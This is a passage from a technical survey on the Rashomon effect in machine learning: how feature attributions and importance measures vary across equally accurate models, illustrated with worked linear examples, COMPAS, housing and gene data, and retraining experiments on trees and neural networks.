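The formula holds for the usual definition of SHAP, which treats features as independent and changes one without adjusting those correlated with it, but not for the version that spreads credit over correlated features. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) extends the formula to additive models, in which each feature contributes through its own curve, and notes that another attribution method, expected gradients, gives the same values.

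Economists usually vary the list of covariates, whereas machine-learning researchers more often consider every model that predicts well. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described choosing the best five-variable regression from thirty variables. Of the 142,506 candidates, many fit almost as well as the best one but differ in which variables appear to matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

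### The near-optimal set

The near-optimal set, or Rashomon set, contains every model in a chosen class whose loss is within a stated tolerance of the best. For linear models, the loss is usually the mean squared error. If the tolerance allows it to rise by e, the slope of feature j can be anywhere in the range

b_j ± √( e × [Σ⁻¹]_jj )

Here b_j is the least-squares slope, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, and [Σ⁻¹]_jj is the jth diagonal entry of its inverse. For standardised features, that entry equals 1/(1 − R²_j), where R²_j is the share of the variation in feature j that the other features predict.

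If we move the slope of feature j by d and adjust the other slopes to keep the error as low as possible, they offset the part of feature j that the other features predict. The predictions then change only by d times the residual, the part that the other features don't predict. This residual has a variance of 1 − R²_j and is uncorrelated with the least-squares errors, so the mean squared error rises by d² × (1 − R²_j). Setting this increase equal to e and solving for d gives the range.

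Suppose two standardised features, x1 and x2, have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and 0.5 with y.

| Model | Slope of x1 | Slope of x2 | Mean squared error | Rise above the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, least squares | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.744 | – |
| x1 alone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.86% |
| x2 alone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.86% |
| Lowest slope of x1 within 1% | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.751 | 1% |
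| Highest slope of x1 within 1% | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.751 | 1% |

Of these models, a search over subsets would fit only the first three. The near-optimal set also contains every model between them and some slightly beyond, including models that give x1 a negative slope. But the search would also fit models that predict badly, such as the one with an R-squared of 9% in the three-correlation example, which a near-optimal set would exclude.

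The smallest rise in loss that allows a slope of zero is the rise from dropping the feature and refitting. In an unrestricted linear class, a feature's slope therefore has the same sign in every near-optimal model exactly when dropping the feature raises the loss by more than the tolerance. Dropping x1 raises the loss by 0.86%, so the sign of its slope is fragile at a tolerance of 1% but robust at 0.5%, where the slope ranges from 0.06 to 0.45.

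McAleer and Pagan's complaint that extreme bounds merely repackage an F-test is largely right about this version of the check. Dropping a feature raises the loss by a fraction roughly equal to the feature's squared t-value divided by the number of observations, n. A 1% tolerance therefore amounts to a t-test with an unusual threshold, 0.1 × √n. With about 384 observations, the threshold is the usual 1.96. With 10,000, it is 10, so x1 would still count as fragile with a t-value of about 9.3.

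An analyst who wants the range to reflect sampling error can shrink the tolerance as the sample grows. Fisher and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a suitable tolerance makes the range a profile likelihood interval, a standard type of confidence interval. A fixed tolerance is more appropriate for deciding which models would be good enough to use, since a bank might not care about a 1% difference in error even if it were sure the difference was real.

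### Model class reliance

Decision trees have no slopes, so comparing them with linear models requires another measure of importance. Fisher and colleagues use the damage to a model's predictions when a feature becomes uninformative. Their calculation has five steps:

1. Take one model and calculate its ordinary loss.
2. Give each case the feature's value from another case, leave the outcome and the other features alone, and average the loss over all such swaps.
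3. Divide the swapped loss by the ordinary loss. The result, called model reliance, is 1 if the model ignores the feature and 2 if the swaps double its loss.
4. Choose a reference model and a tolerance, and keep every model in the class whose loss is within that tolerance of the reference model's.
5. Find the lowest and highest reliance among those models. This range is called model class reliance.

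For a linear model with two features, the reliance on x1 is

1 + 2 × b1 × (cov(x1, y) − b2 × cov(x1, x2)) / loss

In the example, the least-squares model with both features has a reliance on x1 of 1.18, and the model with x1 alone has a reliance of 1.67. Across all linear models within 1% of the best loss, reliance ranges from 1.00 to 1.73. An analyst looking only at the best model would report that x1 accounts for a modest part of its accuracy, but another model in this set could ignore x1 or depend on it almost entirely.

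Model reliance doesn't measure the direction of a feature's effect, so a narrow range well above 1 could still include some models in which the feature raises the output and others in which it lowers it. Model reliance also differs from what Fisher and colleagues call algorithm reliance, the common practice of dropping a feature and refitting. Refitting without x1 raises the loss by only 0.86%, because the new model can use x2 instead. This shows that x1 is dispensable, but not how much any particular model uses it.

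### A range for a secret model

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary model whose scores US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Outsiders can see the scores but cannot inspect the model. Using data on 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they studied models that predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the defendants reoffended.

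Of the five available features, Fisher and colleagues labelled age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony "admissible", and race and sex "inadmissible". They used a flexible family of kernel regressions as the model class, in which each prediction is based on similarity to reference cases. They fitted a reference model on 500 defendants and calculated reliance on the other 2,873. They set the tolerance at 10% of the cross-validated loss.

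| Features | Reliance of the reference model | Range over good models | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Every good model in the class relied on the admissible features, but at least one did not rely on race or sex. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex play between no role and a modest role in the score, and are less important than the admissible features. The ranges of importance for the two groups of features do not overlap, but their bootstrap intervals do.

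The conclusion about COMPAS requires an assumption that the data cannot confirm, which is that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies for them. It also requires an equivalent assumption about the admissible features. One of these features, the number of prior offences, may itself be a proxy for race because arrest rates differ between groups. A low reliance on race and sex would not rule out an influence of race through prior offences.

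In simulations, Fisher and colleagues tested whether the range contains the true reliance when the model class is slightly wrong. The outcome was a curved function of two features, but every model in the class was linear. With moderate curvature, the intervals for model class reliance still contained the truth at least 95% of the time, while ordinary bootstrap intervals had begun to fail. With stronger curvature both failed, and larger samples generally made the failures worse. The extra protection made the model class reliance intervals about two to four times as wide as the bootstrap intervals.

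### Features that can replace each other

Separate ranges can hide that two features are substitutes. In the two-feature example, model class reliance ranges from 1.00 to 1.73 for both x1 and x2. Leaving out both features would raise the loss by 34%, but a reader might conclude from the ranges that a good model could use neither.

Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, keep this information by recording each model's reliance on all the features together. Each good model is a point with one coordinate per feature, and the points form a cloud, which Dong and Rudin plot two features at a time. In the example, the model with x1 alone is at (1.67, 1.00), the model with x2 alone is at (1.00, 1.67) and the model with both is at (1.18, 1.18). The downward slope shows that good models can rely less on one feature only by relying more on the other.

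The slopes show the same trade-off. Among models within 1% of the best, the slope of x1 ranges from −0.02 to 0.53, but the sum of the two slopes ranges only from 0.43 to 0.60. All these models therefore give a combined attribution between 0.43 and 0.60 to someone one standard deviation above average on both features. The data support a claim about the pair much better than a claim about either feature alone.

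### Listing every good model

*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* describes two ways to find these ranges. An analyst can search directly for the model with the most extreme value, or list all the good models and calculate whatever is needed from the list. Listing is possible only if the set is finite, as it is for decision trees with a limited number of splits. By 2023, software could find and store every near-optimal tree of this kind.

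*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) gives some idea of how misleading a feature ranking from a single tree can be. For each data set, it made three rankings of the features, based on how much removing each feature worsened the best tree, the best 100 trees and the best 10,000 trees. It compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

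| Data set | Best tree compared with 10,000 | Best 100 compared with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Car | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Anneal | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Bank | −0.22 | 0.64 |

For the bank data, the ranking based on the best tree had a slightly negative correlation with the ranking based on 10,000 trees. Rankings based on 100 trees agreed much better with those based on 10,000, with a τ of at least 0.7 on 17 data sets.

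For sparse linear and logistic models, Liu and Lodi list sets of features, each with its single best-fitting model. The near-optimal set is therefore finite, and closer to an econometrician's subset space with a minimum fit than to the continuous set above. To collect it, they change one rule in their branch-and-bound search. The search normally discards a group of feature sets when none can beat the best loss so far, but the modified version discards a group only when none can come within the tolerance of that loss.

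The resulting list gives the share of good models that include each feature, along with the range of its slope and of its reliance. Liu and Lodi tried this on simulated data with 1,000 features. About ten of the features affected the outcome, and neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9. They kept the best 1,000 models with at most ten features and a loss within 10% of the minimum. The features that appeared most often were nearly all real causes. The main exception was feature 599, which appeared in place of its neighbour, feature 600. The two received similar importance scores, so a researcher who saw the scores would know to treat them as interchangeable.

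Keeping only the best 1,000 models may miss the extremes. In the two-feature example, the lowest and highest slopes both come from models at the edge of the tolerance, which this limit would remove first. The remaining models may be enough to rank features, but their range of importance can be too narrow.

### Giving the models weights

Like extreme-bounds analysis, model class reliance treats all models that meet the threshold alike, so a single unusual model can set one end of the range. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) object in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* that such a range shows which values are possible without estimating the importance itself.

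They also found that the range can depend heavily on the sample. They resampled a simulated data set of 124 observations 500 times and listed the near-optimal decision trees each time. The number of trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means no importance, so a tree could predict well without it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would make the feature essential.

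The Rashomon Importance Distribution replaces the range with a distribution. For each resample, the analyst lists the near-optimal models and calculates the share in which the feature's importance is at most k. Averaging this share over the resamples gives the value of the distribution at k:

RID(k) = average over resamples of (good models with importance ≤ k) / (all good models)

Each resample has equal weight, so a resample with ten thousand good trees counts no more than one with ten. A model that is near-optimal in many resamples is counted in each of them, which favours models that do not depend on a few unusual observations.

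Even without resampling, weighting the near-optimal models can change the impression that a range gives. In the two-feature example, some models within the 1% tolerance have a negative slope on x1, so its sign is fragile in Leamer's sense. But if every point in the near-optimal set counts equally, only about 1% of the set has a negative slope.

Equal weights are still a choice, much like a prior in Bayesian model averaging. The distribution depends partly on how many ways each rule can be written within the model class. If a class contains hundreds of trees that express nearly the same rule and only one that expresses a rival rule, the common rule will dominate the distribution, even if both predict equally well.

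Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems. It and four of the competing methods perfectly separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. A harder test was whether an interval calculated from one data set would contain a feature's importance in the true model for 500 new data sets. Their intervals did so about 95% of the time, while those from each competing method in this test almost never did for at least one feature.

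They then looked for genes associated with high levels of HIV RNA in 14,614 infected cells from two donors. The top result was LINC00486, a gene not previously linked to HIV. The probability that its importance was above zero was 78.4%. Model class reliance would have missed it, because the gene's importance range included zero in 96.2% of the resamples.

This result is useful to a laboratory choosing which genes to test. But more than a fifth of the distribution is at or below zero, so the result does not support the stronger claim by Donnelly and colleagues that the gene is necessary for good models. It would also fail the 95% standard that Sala-i-Martin applied to growth regressions.

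The theory behind the method assumes that models with nearly the same loss as the true model also give features nearly the same importance. This can be a poor approximation at any practical tolerance. In the two-feature example, the models with x1 alone and x2 alone have identical losses but opposite feature importances. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) also considers how to measure importance over sets of near-optimal models when some variables are unobserved.

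### Averages over refitted models

An older way to combine models, Shapley regression values, refits the regression for every subset of features. For each subset that lacks feature j, the analyst calculates how much the prediction changes when feature j enters and the regression is refitted. The Shapley regression value is a weighted average of these changes. With p features, a subset S has the weight

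|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!

where |S| is the number of features in the subset. This is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j.

For someone one standard deviation above average on both x and s in the three-correlation example, the prediction is 0 with no features, 0.30 with x alone, 0.70 with s alone and 0.625 with both. Adding x first raises the prediction by 0.30, and adding it after s lowers the prediction by 0.075. The Shapley regression value of x is the average of these two changes, 0.11.

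Extreme bounds would show both ends of the disagreement, which the Shapley regression value hides behind a small positive number. The Shapley weights also do not depend on how well each regression fits. Half of the weight goes to the regression on x alone, which explains 9% of the variation, and without that regression the value would be negative.

Instead of refitting, SHAP usually uses masking, which keeps one fitted model and fills in the missing features from background data. For the same person, SHAP applied to the model with both features gives x an attribution of −0.19, its slope in that model, instead of 0.11. A SHAP value therefore depends on the choice of model, however many feature subsets the software averages over.

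### Attributions that all good models share

Laberge and colleagues propose reporting only what holds across all good models. They check whether a feature's attribution has the same sign in every near-optimal model and, if so, whether it is always larger or always smaller than another feature's. When the order of two features' importance differs among these models, the method leaves the pair unranked, so the result is a partial order.

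For linear and additive models, the slope formula extends to any fixed weighted sum of the model's parameters. The sum's range has the same form and is centred on its least-squares value. Once the signs of two attributions are settled, the difference in their sizes is such a sum, so the analyst can check whether its range includes zero.

Laberge and colleagues applied this to the prices of 1,446 houses, using an additive model with 15 features. They allowed the error to rise by 200 dollars, a small amount for houses priced between about 50,000 and 500,000 dollars. For the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000 dollars, low overall quality and a very small first floor lowered the prediction in every good model and were among the most important reasons for it. The house also had no garage, which clearly lowered the prediction in the best-fitting model. The sign of this effect varied among the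 good models, so the method left the feature out.

Models that agree can still be inaccurate, though. Another house sold for 466,000 dollars, but the near-optimal models predicted prices between 350,000 and 415,000. Every one of them underestimated the price by at least 51,000 dollars, including those that agreed on the reasons for it.

How much the models agree also depends on how the tolerance was set and which features were kept. Laberge and colleagues chose the tolerance by plotting how many statements survived at each level and looking for a bend in the curve. This is sensible if the aim is a useful explanation, but it means the amount of agreement is partly a result of searching for it. They had also removed one feature from each pair with a rank correlation above 0.55, because they expected correlated features to make the models disagree more.

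In the two-feature example, if the analyst discards the correlated feature x2 at the start, the slope of x1 is 0.50, and a 1% tolerance allows it to vary only from 0.41 to 0.59. The slope is then positive in every good model, but only because the analyst removed the feature that could have replaced x1.

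## Retraining experiments on feature attributions

Researchers usually study the range of attributions for neural networks by training many models on the same data and comparing their attributions. Two attributions for the same person can differ because the models differ, the attribution methods differ, or the method relies on random sampling. Only a difference between models is evidence about the near-optimal set, so an experiment has to hold the attribution method and its random sampling fixed.

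### Is it the model or the method?

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) kept each trained model fixed and applied six attribution methods to it. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a linear model has a slope of 0.5 for x1 and 0.1 for x2, and a person is 0.1 above average on x1 and 2 above average on x2. A gradient method uses the slopes alone, so it ranks x1 first. SHAP multiplies each slope by the distance from the average, which gives 0.05 and 0.2, so it ranks x2 first. Both results describe this model correctly, but they aren't evidence about any other model.

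Rerunning one method on one model can also change the ranking of features. SHAP's background data are often a random sample of only 100 cases. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, varied the training seed and the background sample separately. Retraining generally caused more of the disagreement on the smaller datasets (392 and 988 rows), while resampling the background generally caused more on the larger ones (about 45,000 rows). An analyst who changes both at once on a large dataset could easily mistake noise in the estimate for a difference between models.

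Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) ran an early retraining experiment in *Agree to Disagree*. They retrained the same architectures with different random seeds, data orders and dropout rates, then trained a classifier to tell which of two models had produced a given attribution. Their consistency score is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. For SHAP attributions, the score was 0.33 for networks reading chest X-rays, below 0.07 for single networks reading handwritten digits, and 0.94 for support vector machines.

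This score measures whether the differences are detectable, not how large they are, so even a tiny systematic difference would bring it to zero. The high score for support vector machines is also less impressive than it looks, because their training problem has a single best solution and changing the seed therefore has little effect.

### Comparing classes of model

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared different kinds of model on 24 tabular datasets. The models were a logistic regression, a random forest, and three from the packages XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which build decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each model was trained on every dataset with default settings, once for each of three random seeds, giving 360 trained models in total.

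Thackshanaramana kept only the test cases that all five models labelled the same way, an average of 68.3%, and calculated each model's SHAP values for those cases. Comparing the five models in all ten possible pairs gave 93,510 comparisons. Thackshanaramana measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ.

In 35.4% of the comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5, which Thackshanaramana counts as substantial disagreement. That rate falls to 18.0% with a threshold of 0.3 and rises to 57.7% with a threshold of 0.7. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

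A further experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the disagreement comes from the class of model. This fits the linear and tree-based models reasonably well, but two neural networks agreed with each other hardly more than a linear model agreed with a tree. Thackshanaramana calls this a limitation of the explanation and suspects that random initialisation causes it.

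The disagreement often involved features that matter to an auditor. For 200 people in a census dataset, XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income category. XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor checking for reliance on sex would have flagged only the logistic regression.

A low rank correlation does not mean that an attribution changed sign, so the 35.4% is not a rate of fragility in Leamer's sense and is not comparable with the failure rates from the growth regressions.

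### Same label, different function

Thackshanaramana calls two models "prediction-equivalent" if they give the same labels. But classifiers usually calculate a score or probability first, and a probability of 51% leads to the same label as one of 99%. SHAP also evaluates the model on artificial cases that combine one person's features with those of others, and two models can give different outputs for these cases even if they give the same output for the person.

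Matching labels therefore do not guarantee matching attributions, but identical numerical outputs for every possible input would. Two models that meet this condition have identical SHAP values, given the same definition of SHAP and background data, even if one is a tree and the other a neural network.

The earlier example with two features shows that models can agree on most labels and still have different attributions. One model used only x1 and the other only x2, each with a slope of 0.50, and the features had a correlation of 0.95. If the features are normally distributed and each model labels a case "high" when it predicts an above-average outcome, the models give the same label about 90% of the time. But for someone one standard deviation above average on both features, the first model's attributions are 0.50 for x1 and zero for x2, and the second model's are the reverse. Both models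 are linear, so the disagreement isn't due to a difference in model class.

Thackshanaramana defines models as equivalent if they give the same label to every case in the dataset, but the five models in the main experiment did not meet this definition. On nearly a third of the test cases, at least one model gave a different label from the others. The models also differed in accuracy. Logistic regression averaged 79.2% and XGBoost 82.7%, so logistic regression made about 20% more errors. Thackshanaramana treats all five as near-optimal, but an analyst with a stricter tolerance would have excluded logistic regression, which would have removed every comparison between a tree and a linear model.

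The calculation method also changed with the model class, since Thackshanaramana used an exact algorithm for the trees and a sampling-based one for the logistic regression. Repeated runs showed that sampling noise was small, but they could not reveal a systematic difference between the two algorithms. The gap between the two kinds of pair was 0.078 with LIME, another attribution method, compared with 0.261 with SHAP, but the LIME test covered only five datasets.

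None of this justifies choosing a model for its accuracy and then presenting its SHAP values as the reasons for a decision, a practice Thackshanaramana criticises. An institution could have chosen another model with similar accuracy and given the same person different reasons.

### Perfect agreement between near-copies

To rule out random variation in training, Thackshanaramana fixed the train-test split on each of 20 datasets. The feature attributions of two XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 for XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana regards this as the central empirical result and attributes the entire gap to the model class.

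But the perfect score probably means that the two XGBoost models were identical. By default, XGBoost uses every row and column for each tree, according to its documentation. Without random sampling, a new seed changes almost nothing. The experiment shows that near-deterministic training gives the same attributions twice, but it doesn't show that different tree models agree.

The main experiment offers a better comparison, because its five models were tested on the same cases for each seed. The average correlation was 0.734 between XGBoost and LightGBM and 0.425 between XGBoost and logistic regression. The gap of 0.31 is still sizeable, but it is about half the 0.63 gap in the fixed-split experiment.

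Changing the settings can have a large effect even within one class of model. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using 100 divisions of the data and 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty that shrinks the slopes. The mean accuracy of strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highly. One gene, HMGCS2, was among the top 50 in 73 of 100 strongly regularised models and in none of the weakly regularised ones. Refitting with a new seed would not have shown this difference, because the data and the penalty together determine the solution.

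### Does the theorem follow?

Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem. If the true relationship contains an interaction (the effect of one feature depends on another), then tree models agree with each other more than with linear models, and the gap does not vanish with more data. The proof combines two claims, that the rank correlation between two trees with the same labels approaches 1 and that the correlation between a tree and a linear model stays below 1.

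The argument for the first claim is that if two models almost always give the same label, their average outputs converge, and so do their SHAP values. This reasoning doesn't depend on both models being trees. If it were valid, it would apply equally to a tree and a linear model with the same labels, which would contradict the second claim. And if the SHAP values explain probabilities instead of labels, the reasoning fails even for two trees.

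An attribution can change sign without changing the ranking, but the argument for the second claim equates the two changes. For example, attributions of 3, 0.1 and −2 have the same order as 3, −0.1 and −2, so their rank correlation is 1.

Thackshanaramana also states that, for classes that can represent different functions, the gap is zero if and only if there are no interactions. A counterexample is y = x1² + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and x1 is symmetric around zero. This function has no interaction, so by that claim the gap should be zero. But the best linear model gives x1 a slope of zero and therefore no attribution, while a tree can learn the curve and will give x1 a nonzero attribution.

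The theorem also does not explain the results for neural networks. Without a limit on size, trees and neural networks can approximate essentially the same functions, so under the theorem's exception there should be no lasting gap between them. But their measured agreement was as low as that of any pair in the table.

Much of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A linear model cannot represent curves or interactions, so when the data contain them, it is a different function from a well-fitted tree, and different functions generally have different attributions.

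### Which kind of randomness matters

Neural networks, unlike XGBoost with its default settings, have plenty for a seed to change. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness:

- **Initialisation:** the random weights a network starts with.
- **Data order:** the sequence in which it sees the training examples.
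- **Dropout:** which units training temporarily switches off, a common way to reduce overfitting.

They varied one source at a time while holding the other two fixed, and then varied all three together. For each condition, they trained 100 networks at each of four batch sizes (the number of examples per training step). They used small networks with two hidden layers for three tabular datasets: spoken letters (ISOLET), handwritten digits and simulated waveforms. For two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (objects), they used a larger network, ResNet-20.

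Apicella and colleagues counted a network as near-optimal if its accuracy was within a tolerance of the best in its pool, using tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. For pairs of near-optimal networks that predicted the same class, they measured how many of the most important features the two shared. They repeated this for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features, and with four attribution methods.

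On the tabular data, initialisation mattered most. Networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer top features than networks that differed only in data order or dropout, and varying everything at once also gave low overlap. Different starting weights also often left fewer networks within the tolerance, so the condition with the fewest near-optimal models could have the most disagreement about features. Counting near-optimal models is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their attributions.

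On the image data, the sources of randomness differed less. Apicella and colleagues suggest that top features may coincide by chance more often on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values. But two random selections of 10% share a tenth of their members on average, regardless of the number of features. The reason cannot be determined from these experiments, because the image and tabular experiments used different networks as well as different data.

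The loss tolerance also hardly affected overlap on the images. This is surprising because, in the formula for linear models, tripling the tolerance makes the range of a slope 1.7 times as wide. On Fashion-MNIST, the explanation is that accuracies in each pool had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points, so nearly all the networks qualified even at a small tolerance, and raising it added few. On CIFAR-10, the number of near-optimal networks grew more gradually with the tolerance, so the flat result there is more informative. But it concerns only the average overlap between networks that ordinary training produced. A larger tolerance could still admit much more extreme models that no run reached.

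Differences between seeds can be large enough to change the sign of an estimated effect. *Position* (2026) compared near-optimal networks that differed only in their seeds, on a problem with known gradients. Most of the true gradients were around 0.1, and the variance across seeds exceeded 0.01, so the standard deviation was more than 0.1, as large as most of the gradients.

Broader claims may survive retraining better. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) retrained networks that plan vehicle routes, using four seeds for each design. The stop with the highest attribution was the same in only about half of the comparisons between seeds, while the most important family of features was the same in about 63% to 99%, depending on the design. Similarly, in the two-feature example, the combined attribution of x1 and x2 varied much less than either one alone.

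### What a sample of models can show

As with samples of regressions, one change of sign between two models is enough to prove fragility, however many more models the analyst trains. The analyst needs to confirm that both models meet the tolerance and that the reversal is not noise from the attribution method.

Agreement between runs proves much less. If 100 independent training runs all give a feature the same sign, an analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of runs of that procedure would reverse it. This is useful to a company that retrains its model every month, but it doesn't establish the feature's sign in good models that the procedure rarely or never produces.

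In the two-feature example, retraining by least squares on the same data always gives x1 a slope of 0.26, but linear models within 1% of the best loss have slopes from −0.02 to 0.53. For linear regression, the formula or an exact search can certify this full range. A sample of neural networks reveals only part of the full range, and adding more networks can widen the sampled range but never narrow it.

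*Rashomon Capacity* (2022) makes the same point about predictions, arguing that estimates of disagreement are too low unless researchers can fully characterise the near-optimal set. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) therefore treats one sample of near-optimal models as better than another if it reveals more disagreement.

Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between several models to decide whether an explanation is reliable enough to report. When the average among four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time. The score is a reasonable warning sign, but a high score does not guarantee that another model will agree.

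Analysts are more likely to find a reversal if they deliberately search for one. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* describes a search for a small set of near-optimal models with diverse attributions. The search found a range of attributions at least comparable to those from exhaustive methods, with up to about 100 times fewer models. Finding no reversal in such a search is better evidence of robustness than agreement among random seeds, but it is not proof.

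## What is missing when the model is a neural network

In a linear regression, an analyst can prove that no model in the chosen set reverses the sign of a slope. The analyst can't prove a comparable result for neural networks by training more of them, partly because of the cost of training, but also because most networks lack five things that extreme-bounds analysis relies on and linear regression provides.

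| Ingredient | Linear regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A list of covariates | Named variables, each in or out | Often pixels, tokens or learned internal features |
| Dropping a covariate | Refit the model without it | Usually mask it in a fixed model |
| A quantity to bound | One slope | A gradient that differs from input to input |
| One fit per subset | Yes, unless covariates are exactly collinear | No, the result depends on the seed and settings |
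| Computable extremes | A formula or an exact search | Sampling or a directed search, without a guarantee |

### Inputs that are not variables

An economist can sensibly ask whether inflation belongs in a growth regression, but the same question makes little sense for the pixel in row 12, column 40 in an image classifier, because that pixel shows something different in every photograph.

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that an attribution is meaningful only if different concepts correspond to different units. Patches of neighbouring pixels come fairly close to meeting this condition. A patch showing a dog's ear might matter for its shape, colour or texture, but these interpretations are few and closely related.

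Tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, do much worse. Zhang and Wang give the example of "Socrates" in the syllogism concluding that Socrates is mortal. A high attribution for that token could reflect the name, its role as a logical variable, its position as the subject of a premise, or just the capital letter. Deleting the token removes all of these at once.

Single neurons inside a language model are also poor units of analysis. The model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The analyst therefore has to learn a usable list of internal features, and the list depends on the method used to learn it.

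### Masking is not refitting

With a network, researchers usually mask an input instead of refitting the model without it, and the two methods can give different results. In the earlier example, two features, x1 and x2, have a correlation of 0.95 and a least-squares slope of 0.26 each. For someone one standard deviation above average on both, the prediction is 0.51. Masking x1 by setting it to its average lowers the prediction by 0.26. Refitting without x1 lowers it by only 0.01, because the slope of x2 rises to 0.50.

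Extreme-bounds analysis looks for that rise in the slope of x2. Masking cannot reveal it, because masking one input of a fixed linear model leaves every other slope unchanged. A search over masks would therefore give identical upper and lower bounds, however fragile the slope was. In a network, masking one input can change the gradient for another, but only because the two interact inside that model.

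Masking also creates unusual inputs. If the two features are normally distributed, only about one person in 640 has a gap between them as large as the one that masking x1 creates here. The training data may contain almost nothing like it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) objects to SHAP and similar methods on the grounds that the change in output may reflect how the model extrapolates, not what the feature does.

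Training on randomly masked inputs helps with both problems. When x1 is hidden, the best prediction from x2 alone is 0.50 × x2, the same as refitting gives. A network that learned this task perfectly would give the best prediction for every subset of inputs. How close a real network comes depends on how well it was trained.

### A different slope at every input

A network's nearest equivalent to a slope is its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input variable increases slightly. For the function x², the gradient is −2 at x = −1 and 2 at x = 1, so the sign changes within a single model. An analyst has to specify which input values the claim is about, or average over many of them.

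A gradient can also be a poor guide to how much a feature matters. Suppose a model's output is the probability 1/(1 + e^(−5x)). At x = 1 the gradient is only 0.03, but changing x to 0 lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.50. As Madsen and colleagues point out, people usually want to know what happens when a feature is removed or changed substantially, and the gradient approximates that effect only if the model is nearly linear over the whole change. The bounds on a gradient could therefore be narrow and close to zero even if every model depends heavily on the feature.

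### Many fits and no formula

Least squares gives one slope for each subset of covariates. A network retrained on the same subset with a new seed can give a different attribution, as the retraining experiments showed. Some differences between runs are harmless, such as a reordering of the hidden units, which changes the list of weights but not the function or its attributions. Fixing the seed makes the result reproducible, but the choice of network is still arbitrary.

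The exact search over subsets can discard groups of models partly because adding a covariate to a least-squares regression never lowers its R-squared. Adding an input to a network can worsen its fit to the training data if training settles on a poor solution. There is also no general formula linking a network's gradients to its R-squared, so the search cannot safely rule out a group of networks without training them.

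### When any function is allowed

An analyst could ignore subsets and compute the range of the gradient over all functions that predict nearly as well as the best one. Without further restrictions, that range is unbounded.

Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to any model of one feature changes the output by at most 0.001, but it can change the gradient by as much as 10 in either direction. A wave with the same amplitude and a higher frequency can change the gradient by any amount. So if the output is allowed to vary at all, the gradient at a given input can have either sign.

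If the inputs are related, a model's gradients can change without changing its predictions on real cases. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every real case. The models x1 and −4·x1 + 5·x2 then give the same predictions on those cases, but the gradient for x1 is 1 in the first model and −4 in the second.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this. It assumes that real data lie on a d-dimensional surface inside a much larger D-dimensional space, with one dimension for each input. Most combinations of pixel values, for example, don't look like photographs. A model's predictions on the surface determine its gradient along the surface but not across it. So for any classifier, there is another that makes identical predictions on the surface but has almost any chosen pattern of gradients. After rescaling, the mean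 squared error between the chosen and achieved gradients is at most d/D.

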